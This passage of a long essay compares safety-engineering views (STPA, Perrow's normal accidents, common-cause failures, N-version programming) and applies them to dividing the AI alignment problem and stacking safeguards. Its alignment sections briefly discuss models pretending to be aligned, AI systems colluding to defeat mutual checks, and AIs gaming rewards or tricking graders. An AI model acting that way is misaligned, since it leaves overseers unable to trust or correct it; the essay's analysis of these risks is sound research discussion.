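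Small errors of wording can matter at this stage. Suppose a door covers a high-voltage supply and a controller must cut the power when the door is open. That rule does not cover the case where the sensor fails to report the door's position. A better rule is to cut the power unless the controller has confirmed that the door is shut.

By the end of an STPA, each component has its own list of rules, and separate teams can work on the components. The rules look much like the contracts that defenders of part-by-part work recommend, but Leveson derives them differently. For the reactor's computer, she starts with the release of toxic chemicals and works down to what the computer must never do, whereas someone writing a contract might start with what the computer does and what it needs from other components. In her view, engineers can build the parts separately, but they can't discover a part's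 safety requirements by studying that part alone.

### Whether the method is worth the work

The analysis is larger than a table with sixteen places suggests, because whether a command is safe depends on the state of the plant. Suppose the analysts distinguish two positions of the catalyst valve, three levels of water flow and whether there is an alarm. The plant then has twelve states, and checking four commands in each state gives 48 cases. Every further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases.

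The fourth step, building scenarios, has no such count. *Engineering a Safer World* describes finding the scenarios as the usual "magic" step, like working out the contents of a fault tree, though STPA gives the analyst more guidance. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help new practitioners who may get stuck and partly to let reviewers look for gaps.

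Leveson replies that STPA costs less than the older methods, particularly once people have training and experience. Engineers who used it on the American missile defence system found the effort predictable, because they could stop when they had examined every control action. Analysts can also start before a detailed design exists. She warns that changing a finished design is more expensive than changing a requirement early, and very likely to introduce other problems. But she acknowledged in 2026 that the costs still had to be compared scientifically, at least with those of the main method used in chemical plants.

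Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that a thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident. For example, the reactor's mechanical interlock would keep the catalyst out while the water valve was shut, whatever had gone wrong in the software.

### The missing probabilities

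An STPA identifies unsafe commands and produces scenarios and rules, but it does not estimate probabilities. A manufacturer therefore cannot use it to show the FAA that a catastrophic condition will occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Leveson thinks the numbers are often misleading. She describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, where the operator was supposed to open the second if the first did not work. The operator ordered the first valve open and the indicator lights came on, so he left the second alone. But the lights showed only that power had reached the first valve. It was still shut, and there was an explosion. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail at the same time, but it had ignored the wiring of the lights.

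In another of her cases, the manufacturer of an airliner's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, and one of the malfunctions also cut power to the system meant to clear the smoke.

Leveson argues that an analyst who knew enough to put a probability on a design flaw should remove the flaw instead. Under STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. She calls attempts to extend probability calculations to software, management and complex human decisions a "dead end".

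Her argument is strong for design errors, where Butler and Finelli's doubts about measuring software reliability support it, but weaker for parts that wear out. An engineer choosing between two and three elevator channels needs to know how often a channel fails, which STPA does not estimate. "The power of the controls" also has no unit, so two analysts may disagree about whether a control is strong enough and be unable to settle it by calculation. In her 2004 paper, Leveson herself expected the new kind of analysis to add to the failure-based methods. An aircraft maker can use STPA to find the misleading indicator light and a fault tree to decide how many valves to fit.

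### Whether STAMP explains too much

Almost any accident can be described as inadequate control. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings did not close a gap in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Most people would say the seals failed. In STAMP's terms, they did not adequately control the release of gas, but this wording adds no information. Since a broken part, a careless manager and a missing regulation all count as inadequate control, it is hard to imagine an accident that would show STAMP to be wrong.

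Leveson calls STAMP a theoretical model of causes rather than a tool, and defends it by pointing to the questions it leads investigators to ask. For the *Challenger* accident, these include why engineers chose the joint that failed, why nobody found the flaw during development, and how managers responded to reports of seal erosion on earlier flights and to engineers' worries about cold weather. She also reports that her group's STAMP analyses found more causes than the official accident reports did.

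Those are good questions, but a thorough investigator could ask them without STAMP. A longer list of causes is also weak evidence for STAMP when the investigators already know the outcome, because they can keep adding people who might have prevented the accident. STPA is easier to test. Analysts who have not heard about an accident can apply it to the design, and others can then check whether their scenarios include what happened.

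## The view that added safeguards create new accidents

Leveson believes that engineers can control a system's interactions if they start from the whole system. Charles Perrow, the sociologist from whom she took the term "system accident", was less hopeful. After Three Mile Island, he concluded that certain systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) also argued that the usual remedy, adding warnings and safeguards, makes a system more complex and may help create new kinds of accident. Two years later, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

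Perrow's view became known as normal accident theory. He used "normal" to mean that the accidents follow from the way the system is built, though they may still be rare.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's book opens with someone who misses a job interview. A cracked coffee pot delays breakfast, and the person rushes out, locking the house and car keys inside. A friend has the spare key, and the neighbour's car has broken down. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, so there are no free taxis either.

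Each mishap is trivial, and nearly all of them had a backup. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, an online summary of Perrow's book, reports that he attributed the outcome to the structure of the whole system rather than to any individual failure. For example, the taxi was supposed to be the backup for the bus, but one dispute made both unavailable.

Perrow called this a system accident, in which several failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. If the designers anticipated the interaction, he called it a component failure accident. His system accidents usually start with something breaking, unlike the English reactor accident, in which nothing broke.

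Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to such accidents. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other outside the normal sequence of production, and operators may not see or understand the effect in time. Tight coupling, a term Perrow borrowed from mechanics, means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so a change in one part quickly changes the next.

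Perrow thought the danger came from combining complexity with tight coupling. A university is complex, and its departments affect each other in odd ways, but there is usually time to sort out the results. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers know the ways it can fail well enough to plan for them. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may have to act before they know what is happening.

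Perrow also thought these systems were hard to manage. Because they are complex, operators must be free to investigate and improvise on the spot, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion and so requires strict central control. He doubted that an organisation could do both at once, and he thought society should not build such systems if their accidents would be catastrophic.

Disasters soon made the theory more credible. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) lists Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which all happened after the book came out. It also reports that investigators now look for unexpected interactions and often find them. But the investigators already knew the outcome, which weakens this support just as it weakens STAMP's longer lists of causes. The theory also doesn't predict an accident rate, so a plant that runs safely for forty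 years doesn't refute it.

### The plate that blocked the coolant

The 1966 accident at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan is a good test of Perrow's claim about safeguards, because the part that caused it was there only for safety.

Fermi 1 was a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Its fuel was much more highly enriched than an ordinary reactor's, so if the core melted, the fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction there. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), someone raised this problem when the design was nearly complete. The engineers added sloping metal guides below the core to spread out any molten fuel, and covered them with thin liners of zirconium, which has a high melting point.

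In June 1966, workers noticed that the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than the sodium leaving the others. In August, with the reactor at half power, it was 40 to 47 per cent hotter. The workers suspected the thermometers, so they moved four of the hot elements to new positions to see whether the high readings would move with them.

They restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon, at about 15 per cent of full power, some readings were still too high, and the operators had needed to withdraw the control rods further than they expected. At 3:09 pm the radiation alarms went off, and the operators shut the reactor down. Two fuel elements had partly melted.

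Workers did not find the cause until August 1967, when they lowered a periscope into the vessel and saw a loose piece of zirconium over the coolant nozzles, according to HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, reports that 97 per cent of the flow to the damaged elements had been blocked. NRC's *Fermi*, the American nuclear regulator's page on the site, records no abnormal release of radiation, but the reactor stayed shut for three years and nine months. The liners had been installed in case the coolant flow stopped completely. Analysts later decided that this could not happen, and the plant did without the missing liners, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*.

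The accident shows that a safeguard can cause what it is meant to prevent, but it is weaker evidence that such accidents are inevitable. Lochbaum points out that the design's reviewers could have asked what would happen if a liner broke loose. Engineers doing an FMEA ask that question about every part, one at a time. The plant also had slack, since the first warning came about four months before the fuel melted. The workers' mistake about the thermometers fits Perrow's view better. They had the right information, but they couldn't tell a blocked nozzle from a bad instrument.

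### Guards who make a site less secure

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

One reason is that any guard might help a thief. Suppose that 1 guard in 1,000 would, and that a single one is enough to let the thief in. A site with 10 guards has about a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with 50 has about a 5 per cent chance. The extra guards also make an attack from outside harder, so whether the site is safer depends on which effect is larger.

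Sagan's other reasons concern how people behave when they know they have backup. A guard who expects a colleague to check a door may not check it. Managers who believe they have an extra margin of safety may use it up by taking more risk.

Dulac and colleagues describe a case of this last kind. The joint that failed on *Challenger* had two O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if the first did not. Managers launched in cold weather partly because they were confident in the second ring. The first ring's failure led to the second's.

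### How shared causes undo the arithmetic

Dulac and colleagues also describe an L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after leaving Miami. Mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to all three without the O-rings that seal them. An engineer who treated engine failures as independent would have put the chance of losing oil pressure in all three close to zero.

This was a common-cause failure. A simple way to include such failures in a calculation is to suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures also disables its twin. Take the aircraft elevator again, with two channels that each fail 1 time in 10,000, and suppose that 5 per cent of those failures are shared. If p is the chance that one channel fails, then

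P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

= 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)²

≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

The pair fails about 5 times in a million, roughly 500 times more often than it would if the two failures were independent. Nearly all of this comes from the first term. The second term, which covers separate faults that happen to coincide, adds less than 1 in 100 million.

If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable, but 5 per cent of its failures are still shared, the pair also becomes ten times more reliable. It would become a hundred times more reliable if the channels failed independently. A third channel adds almost nothing if the shared causes disable all three. The system then still fails 5 times in a million, whereas multiplying the three channels' failure probabilities gives 1 in a trillion.

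However, the pair is still 20 times more reliable than one channel. Shared causes of failure make a backup less useful than it looks, but they do not by themselves make it harmful. A backup is harmful only if it causes problems of its own, as at Fermi 1, or leads people to take more risks.

Engineers can measure how often redundant components fail together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, used a database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the American nuclear regulator. For one class of motor-driven pump, installed in pairs, about 1.1 per cent of failure events disabled both pumps. Among failures caused by the pumps' surroundings, such as heat, vibration or debris, the share was about 3.5 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a pair of our elevator channels would fail about a hundred times more often than if their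 failures were independent.

The same database contains some evidence against Perrow's pessimism. American nuclear plants recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001, or about 33 a year, but only 13 in the four years 2017–2020, or about 3 a year. Events that completely disabled every component in a redundant group fell from 25 to 2. These counts cover equipment failures, not accidents, so they do not show that unforeseen combinations have become rarer. But they do suggest that safeguards in a complex, tightly coupled industry need not get steadily worse at backing each other up. Ma and colleagues now have too few events to estimate the shares well.

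### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so a second copy doesn't protect against a design error. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side and vote on the answer. The scientists hoped that the teams would make independent mistakes.

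John Knight of the University of Virginia and Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested this in an experiment they presented in 1985 and published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at the two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile. The specification set out what the program had to do, and the students chose the method. The programs ranged from 310 to 781 lines. Each had to pass a test on 200 typical inputs, after which the researchers ran it on a million more, generated to resemble real use.

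The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent, and the worst was 0.9 per cent. But they failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain, and Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Voting still helped, as groups of three failed about 4 times in 100,000, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. But if three programs with the average failure rate had failed independently, at least two would have failed together only about 1.5 times in a million. Assuming independence therefore made the group look more than 25 times more reliable than it was.

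Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and some of his former students objected that the experiment had used casual classroom programming. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams had worked in six languages, and the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

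Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a vote compares outputs. In their experiment, programs often failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, and programmers got them wrong in different ways. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience and a student at the other university with none wrote programs whose faults caused failures on the same inputs.

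The best evidence on their side is a second experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt tested 20 programs written at four universities, using a method close to the one Avizienis preferred. Knight and Leveson report that this group also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Votes among three programs failed 2 times in 10,000, compared with 60 in 10,000 for single programs.

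Both experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications. They objected to relying on the method to meet a limit such as one failure in a billion hours, which nobody had shown it could reach, but they did not call for a ban. The question has come back because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. This removes the old objection about cost, but someone still has to run the versions on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

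### Organisations that seem to escape

The Berkeley researchers who became known for the idea of the high-reliability organisation wanted to know why some organisations that do dangerous work have few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, a study of flight operations on aircraft carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) granted that Perrow's view seemed well grounded in experience and theory, but they were interested in the exceptions.

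Their answer was mostly about how people work together. Leaders treat safety and performance as joint priorities, and the organisation tries to learn from near misses and imagined accidents as well as real ones. The chain of command is clear, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and a senior officer supervises them. If this works as described, an organisation can combine central control with local freedom, which Perrow doubted, and redundancy among people does some good.

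Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, were not convinced. One of the Berkeley researchers had defined a high-reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. But a dangerous activity could fail at almost any second, so an organisation with a death every day might meet this definition. Aircraft carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate by the more usual measure, which is accidents for a given amount of activity.

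They also argued that the organisations in these studies were the wrong ones for testing Perrow's theory. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers, and because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The sailor's authority is safe because he can stop a landing but can't order one. If these systems are simple and loosely coupled, Perrow would have predicted their good record.

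The Berkeley group had described carriers very differently. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that flight operations took place in the "least stable environment" of any they had studied. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts wrote in *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* that nobody on or off the ship could know every task that a safe flight required. Dulac and colleagues reply with a passage in which La Porte and another colleague say that people in such organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. Both descriptions could be true, since a crew may understand each machine well even if nobody can follow the whole operation. In that case, it is unclear whether a carrier counts as complex.

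Perrow's theory has a serious weakness, because neither complexity nor coupling has a unit, and careful people can put the same ship in opposite categories. It is tempting to classify a system after the fact, calling it loosely coupled because it has been safe. Dulac and colleagues mostly avoid this by pointing to design features, such as the sectors, that anyone could have checked beforehand. Analysts also have some freedom in deciding what counts as a part. RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a note on an aviation example, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. On that reading, some of Perrow's system accidents are failures of a component that nobody had listed.

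The high-reliability studies are open to doubt too. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the researchers looked at units within larger organisations, and flight operations are only one of the things a carrier does. Good habits can also lapse quickly. Before an American submarine, the *Greeneville*, hit a Japanese fishing boat, the sonar operator and a technician had both deferred to their captain, although their jobs required them to question his actions. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an anaesthesia safety foundation, describes the crew as going from high reliability to low within hours.

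Putting safety first is also harder for organisations that exist to do something else. NASA could have avoided every shuttle accident by never launching, but its purpose was to fly. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or would leave it relying on a backup. At any one time, more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with potential problems in these components unresolved. Telling managers to prioritise safety would not have told them which problems to fix first.

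Leveson and her colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents, and that redundancy can add to both. Their main objection is that he considers almost no remedy except redundancy, when engineers have better ones, many of which make a system simpler. For example, a plant can replace a toxic material with a harmless one, or use connectors that cannot be joined the wrong way round. Other measures, such as lifeboats on a ship, reduce the harm from an accident even if nobody predicted its cause.

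Fermi 1's engineers could not have made their fuel harmless, because a breeder reactor needs that kind of fuel. But they could have asked earlier whether the coolant flow could ever stop completely, and left the liners out. People generally choose complex, tightly coupled designs because they do more or cost less, and a simpler design usually gives up some of those benefits. Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Where they cannot, someone has to decide how much risk the benefits are worth, and one option is to follow Perrow's advice and not build the system.

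## The same disagreement about AI alignment

Engineers can identify the parts of a reactor or an aircraft, such as valves and elevators, even when they disagree about how those parts interact. Alignment researchers who want to divide up their problem first have to decide what its parts are. They disagree about that, and also about whether solving every part would solve the whole problem.

### The case for splitting

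Splitting a problem can leave much less to search through. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* points out that in a well-divided problem, the degrees of freedom (the choices a solution leaves open) add up instead of multiplying. For example, ten yes-or-no design choices in a training method make 1,024 possible combinations. If the choices fall into two groups of five that don't affect each other, a team can settle each group separately and consider only 32 + 32 = 64 combinations. If the groups do affect each other, the choices that look best within each group may not form the best overall combination.

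Splitting the problem might also bring in more people. Alignment researchers have no agreed description of their problem, so it is hard for a mathematician or a computer scientist to work on part of it. Some researchers would accept subproblems that are individually harder if an established field knows how to work on them. In one such proposal, computer scientists would build an optimiser that takes any mathematical function and finds an input that scores higher than any a human organisation could find. Other people would write human values as a function, and the optimiser would look for a plan that scores well on it. That plan should score better than "do nothing", since people can think of doing nothing themselves.

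The two halves are less separate than they look. The computer scientists could do their half without any view about ethics, but a very strong optimiser would also find plans that scored well only because of a mistake in the function, so the function has to be more exact as the optimiser gets stronger.

Much depends on where the problem can be divided. The 2023 version of *The Plan*, a research agenda by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, retells a conversation in which one person argues that a large group can do big things only by dividing the work so that teams need to consult each other about little more than, say, building space. The other replies that this sounds great if you already have such a division. Wentworth thinks people don't get to choose where a problem divides this cleanly.

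Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, mapped the proposed subgoals and which of them would be enough together. The discussion that followed produced a clear criterion for a good division. Each subproblem should involve only one or a few components of the AI system, such as the training data, the training objective or the network's architecture. Different teams could then work on different components, and solving one subproblem would not create trouble in the others. This is nearly the same as requiring hazards to decompose.

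Demski thought splitting the problem was useful even without such clean parts. His example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Its inventor, Scott Garrabrant, first found systems that each had one desirable property, then systems with several, and finally one with all of them. No part of the finished method corresponds to any one property. Garrabrant learned what was possible from the subproblems, but he still had to solve the whole problem at once.

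### Outer and inner alignment

The best-known split follows how developers train a model. They choose a loss function, which measures how bad the model's output is, and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the loss. (Some methods use a reward instead and adjust the model to increase it.) Outer alignment means choosing a loss function that matches what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained model's own objective to match that function. The original definition of inner alignment covered only mesa-optimisers, which are models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective.

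Suppose developers train a cleaning robot. If they reward it for every gram of dust it collects, it can score well by emptying its bag onto the carpet and collecting the same dust again. That is a failure of outer alignment. If they reward it for clean floors, but all the floors in training are white, it may learn to make floors white and later bleach a brown carpet. That is a failure of inner alignment, because the reward was right but the robot learned something else.

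Demski's map has two routes from these subproblems to an AI that behaves well. On one route, the objective has to be right in every situation, and the model has to adopt it and be competent enough to achieve it. On the other, the objective only has to be right on the training data, but the model has to generalise well to new situations. The second route makes outer alignment much easier and generalisation much harder, because a model can usually extend what it learned in more than one way, and in ordinary training only its scores on the training data can guide it to the right one. One suggestion was to settle for acceptable behaviour over a limited period and then retrain the model.

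The components themselves are also hard to separate. Developers training a program to tell cats from dogs can make it call every cat a dog either by swapping the labels in the data or by having the loss function swap them before it calculates the error. Both methods produce the same program. Wentworth concludes that nobody can judge a loss function without the data, so he counts bad data as an outer alignment problem. Evan Hubinger, whose terminology Demski was revising, treats errors caused by distribution shift (a difference between the conditions in training and in use) as a separate problem.

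This disagreement has practical consequences if teams divide their work by these categories. At the steel plant, everyone could see that the signal was broken, but two departments each waited for the other to repair it.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* quotes an interview with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who doubts that anyone can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. Christiano mostly uses the terms to describe one plan, in which developers solve the outer problem first and then the inner one. Turner thinks the two halves of this plan work against each other.

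Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, perhaps by simulating a very clever person who reads the plan. They then train the AI to care only about getting high grades. If the training works, the AI does not care about diamonds. If a strange plan would trick the simulated person into expecting a trillion diamonds, the AI will prefer it to a plan that would really make a million. A cleverer AI is more likely to find such a plan, so the grader has to withstand attacks from the AI it is meant to guide.

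If the grader is accurate only on plans that people can think of, the result is an interaction failure. To rule that out, the grader's specification would have to require accuracy on every plan that a superhuman search could find. Turner thinks that writing such a grader may be harder than the whole alignment problem, and is 95 per cent confident that any grader for a real task would have exploitable errors. Researchers have failed to write a safe objective even for making diamonds, or for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Turner takes this mainly as a sign that grading is the wrong approach, since it does about as badly at specifying the strawberry task as at specifying human values, though many people would take it as a sign that alignment is hard.

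Turner would rather treat the loss function as a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Developers would ask how each round of training changes the model's decision-making habits, and try to produce an AI that cares about diamonds directly. Turner points out that people did not get their values by adopting the objective of their brains' reward circuitry.

The argument is strong against the plan Christiano described, but it does not apply to splitting in general, and Turner exempts some other divisions that have used the same names. It is also unclear whether Turner's alternative avoids the problem. One critic complained that it was easy to dismiss robust reward functions without proposing a specific design. Turner had written an account of how one might train a diamond-making AI, but the critic thought it still relied on a fairly robust reward.

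Another objection is that solving both halves would not be enough. An AI with good intentions might remove the oxygen from the air to prevent corrosion, forgetting that people breathe it. One revised split addresses this by requiring a function that scores everything the AI does, including in rare situations, and a proof that the trained AI scores close to the maximum. If both requirements are met, the AI is safe by construction. But the function has to refer to a mathematical model of the world, so the proof is only as reliable as that model is accurate.

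### Whether good parts make a good whole

Wentworth's more general argument doesn't depend on any particular plan. He knows how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write software for it and how to use that software to train a neural network, but he still doesn't know what is going on inside the trained network. Interpretability, meaning how well people can understand a system, therefore doesn't automatically carry over from the parts to the whole.

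He makes the same argument about other properties. No transistor has goals or tries to deceive anyone, but if an AI with goals is possible, people can build one from transistors. An inspector could check every logic gate while a malicious program ran and find nothing wrong. Aligned agents are a partial exception, because a group of them may also be aligned if each is capable enough to foresee how its actions will affect the whole group. Even well-meaning people in large organisations rarely know enough to do this.

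Wentworth criticizes proposals to divide a trained network among thousands of researchers, each interpreting one small circuit, or to break a task into pieces small enough for a person to oversee. He accepts that some work divides well, such as production lines and competitive markets. But if a plan relies on division throughout, every subproblem must divide into pieces people can manage, and a single one that doesn't could make the plan fail.

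Some replies granted that interpretable parts need not make an interpretable whole, but argued that engineers can choose to combine them so that they do, as they already do with very large software systems. One person thought this was more a matter of engineering than of research, and worried instead that equally powerful systems nobody could interpret would be much easier to build. Another pointed out that someone who understands a transistor can treat it as a switch, and then understand how switches make a memory. In Wentworth's own example, this kind of understanding lasts until the network is trained, a step in which nobody chooses how the pieces fit together.

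The most useful reply was that if the parts have good interfaces and few odd interactions, a fairly large collection of aligned parts could probably avoid serious misalignment. Wentworth agreed that this described the disagreement well. People who want to divide tasks among many humans or AIs generally seem to believe that ordinary language is a good enough interface. Wentworth thinks it is a poor one, because although two people seldom disagree about what "tree" means, customers often fail to tell a seller what they want. Their requests leave out assumptions, and Parnas thought an interface consisted of such assumptions.

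Someone else in the discussion brought up STPA and hoped that researchers could one day map a trained network onto a control structure and analyse it the same way. Researchers would first have to find the controllers inside the network.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes the idea that a field must have one central problem. He argues that in medicine, mechanical engineering and AI capabilities research, much of the progress consists of small improvements to components that barely interact. Wentworth answers that somebody had already solved the central problem in such fields. A mechanical engineer in the discussion takes a middle position, saying that many small things matter in a standardised field, but that a team designing a new surgical robot first has to find out which instruments the robot must hold and how far it must move. If those requirements are wrong, even the best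 design will be wrong. Leveson says much the same about safety requirements.

### Stacking imperfect safeguards

Whichever division is right, the leading AI companies plan to use several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among its principles, which it describes as stacking interventions to get safety through redundancy. According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind has used the same idea in its plans to prevent misuse. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt its safety system around defence in depth. The new system also monitors whole sequences of actions, because a series of permitted actions can still cause harm.

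Dung and Mai use simple arithmetic to show both the attraction and the danger. A single technique that fails 1 time in 100 leaves a risk of 1 in 100. Ten much worse techniques, each failing 1 time in 10, leave a risk of

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or 1 in 10 billion, if they fail independently and all ten have to fail before anything goes wrong. If they always fail together, the risk is 1 in 10, which is worse than with the single good technique. As with the elevator channels, the truth is presumably in between. If 5 per cent of each technique's failures were common-cause failures that disabled all ten, the risk would be about 1 in 200.

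To see how much overlap to expect, they took seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance that a technique brings.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat safeguards in which one checks another.
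- Emergent misalignment: fine-tuning on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways.
- Checking: judging an answer turns out not to be much easier than producing one.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

Their assessment comes out as follows:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
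|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation | – |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI does the rating, following written principles | All except cost | – |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost | – |
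| AI debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation | Cost |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation | – |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | Cost | Capability, collusion |
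| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger one learns from the combined result | Cost, generalisation | – |

Of the 49 combinations, 27 are failures and 3 are unclear. The first three techniques in the table are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven conditions, so using all three adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but cost the most. Companies racing each other may not pay for them, but Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

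They also argue that a technique can be worth having because it fails differently from other techniques, even if it fails more often. Suppose a company has a safeguard that fails 1 time in 10. Adding a second one that fails just as rarely, but always in the same cases, leaves the risk at 1 in 10. Adding a cruder one that fails 3 times in 10, but independently of the first, cuts the risk to 3 in 100.

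Dung and Mai judged all of this rather than measuring it, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. Their text and table do not always agree. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists neither as a failure. They also count capability as a failure of Scientist AI in the text but mark it unclear in the table. Going by the text would raise the number of failures from 27 to 30. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which companies rely on as separate layers.

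A bigger difficulty is that two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without often failing together. Deceptive models might defeat each technique in principle and still seldom get past both at once. The table therefore cannot provide the 5 per cent in the calculation above, or any other figure. To get one, someone would have to test the techniques on the same models and count how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did with their 27 programs.

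*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to write, defend and test software, cites research on many pairs of models in which errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also favoured models that resembled them. If that holds for safety work, using one model to check another may become less effective as both improve.

The arithmetic also assumes that an extra safeguard can't do harm. Dung and Mai do discuss whether the techniques are compatible. Debate and iterated amplification, for example, assume that a model learns its skills and its alignment in the same process, while most companies teach the skills first. Dung and Mai also warn that combining representation engineering with training may teach a model to deceive more effectively. That would weaken every other safeguard that depends on catching deception. This is the kind of harm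 Perrow worried about, and it is a different problem from overlap.

### The questions that divide the sides

Neither the engineers nor the alignment researchers can settle their argument by definition. They part over five questions on which evidence could change someone's mind:

1. **Can people foresee interactions by studying the parts?** Defenders of splitting think they can, given good contracts. Leveson and Perrow, for their different reasons, think they often can't.
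2. **How often do repairs do damage?** If one repair in a thousand makes things worse, testing each one and moving on is a sensible policy. If it is one in ten, engineers need to recheck the rest of the system every time.
3. **Which view explains real accidents?** A broken part or a breached contract supports better work on the parts. An interaction failure supports Leveson, and an accident that a safeguard caused supports Perrow. Many accidents contain some of each, so the answer may depend on which causes the investigators emphasise.
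4. **Does whole-system analysis find more?** In a blind test on the same design, STPA should turn up hazards that FMEA and fault trees miss, and enough of them to be worth any extra work.
5. **Do trained networks have separable parts?** A contract needs a component that stays the same component while engineers work on the others. Developers choose the data and the loss function, but training determines what goes on inside the network, and it may spread one behaviour across many places or use one place for many behaviours. If so, defenders of splitting would have to look for their components outside the network, in the filters, monitors and permissions around it.

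## Telephone and car features that conflict when combined

Telephone networks are a good test of whether people can foresee harmful interactions by studying the parts. A feature is an addition to the basic service of connecting two people, such as call forwarding or voicemail. Features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone exchanges, as the AT&T researcher Pamela Zave explains in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999). Different developers usually add them at different times and test each one alone. But they all modify the same basic service, so one feature can change how another behaves when both are active. Engineers call this a feature interaction.

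### Two conflicts on the telephone

Suppose Ana subscribes to call waiting and to forwarding when busy. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on telephone services, uses this pair as its first example. While Ana is talking to a friend, someone else rings. Call waiting should play a tone so that she can switch to the new caller. Forwarding should send the new caller to another number, because her line is busy. The exchange cannot do both, so one feature will not work as described.

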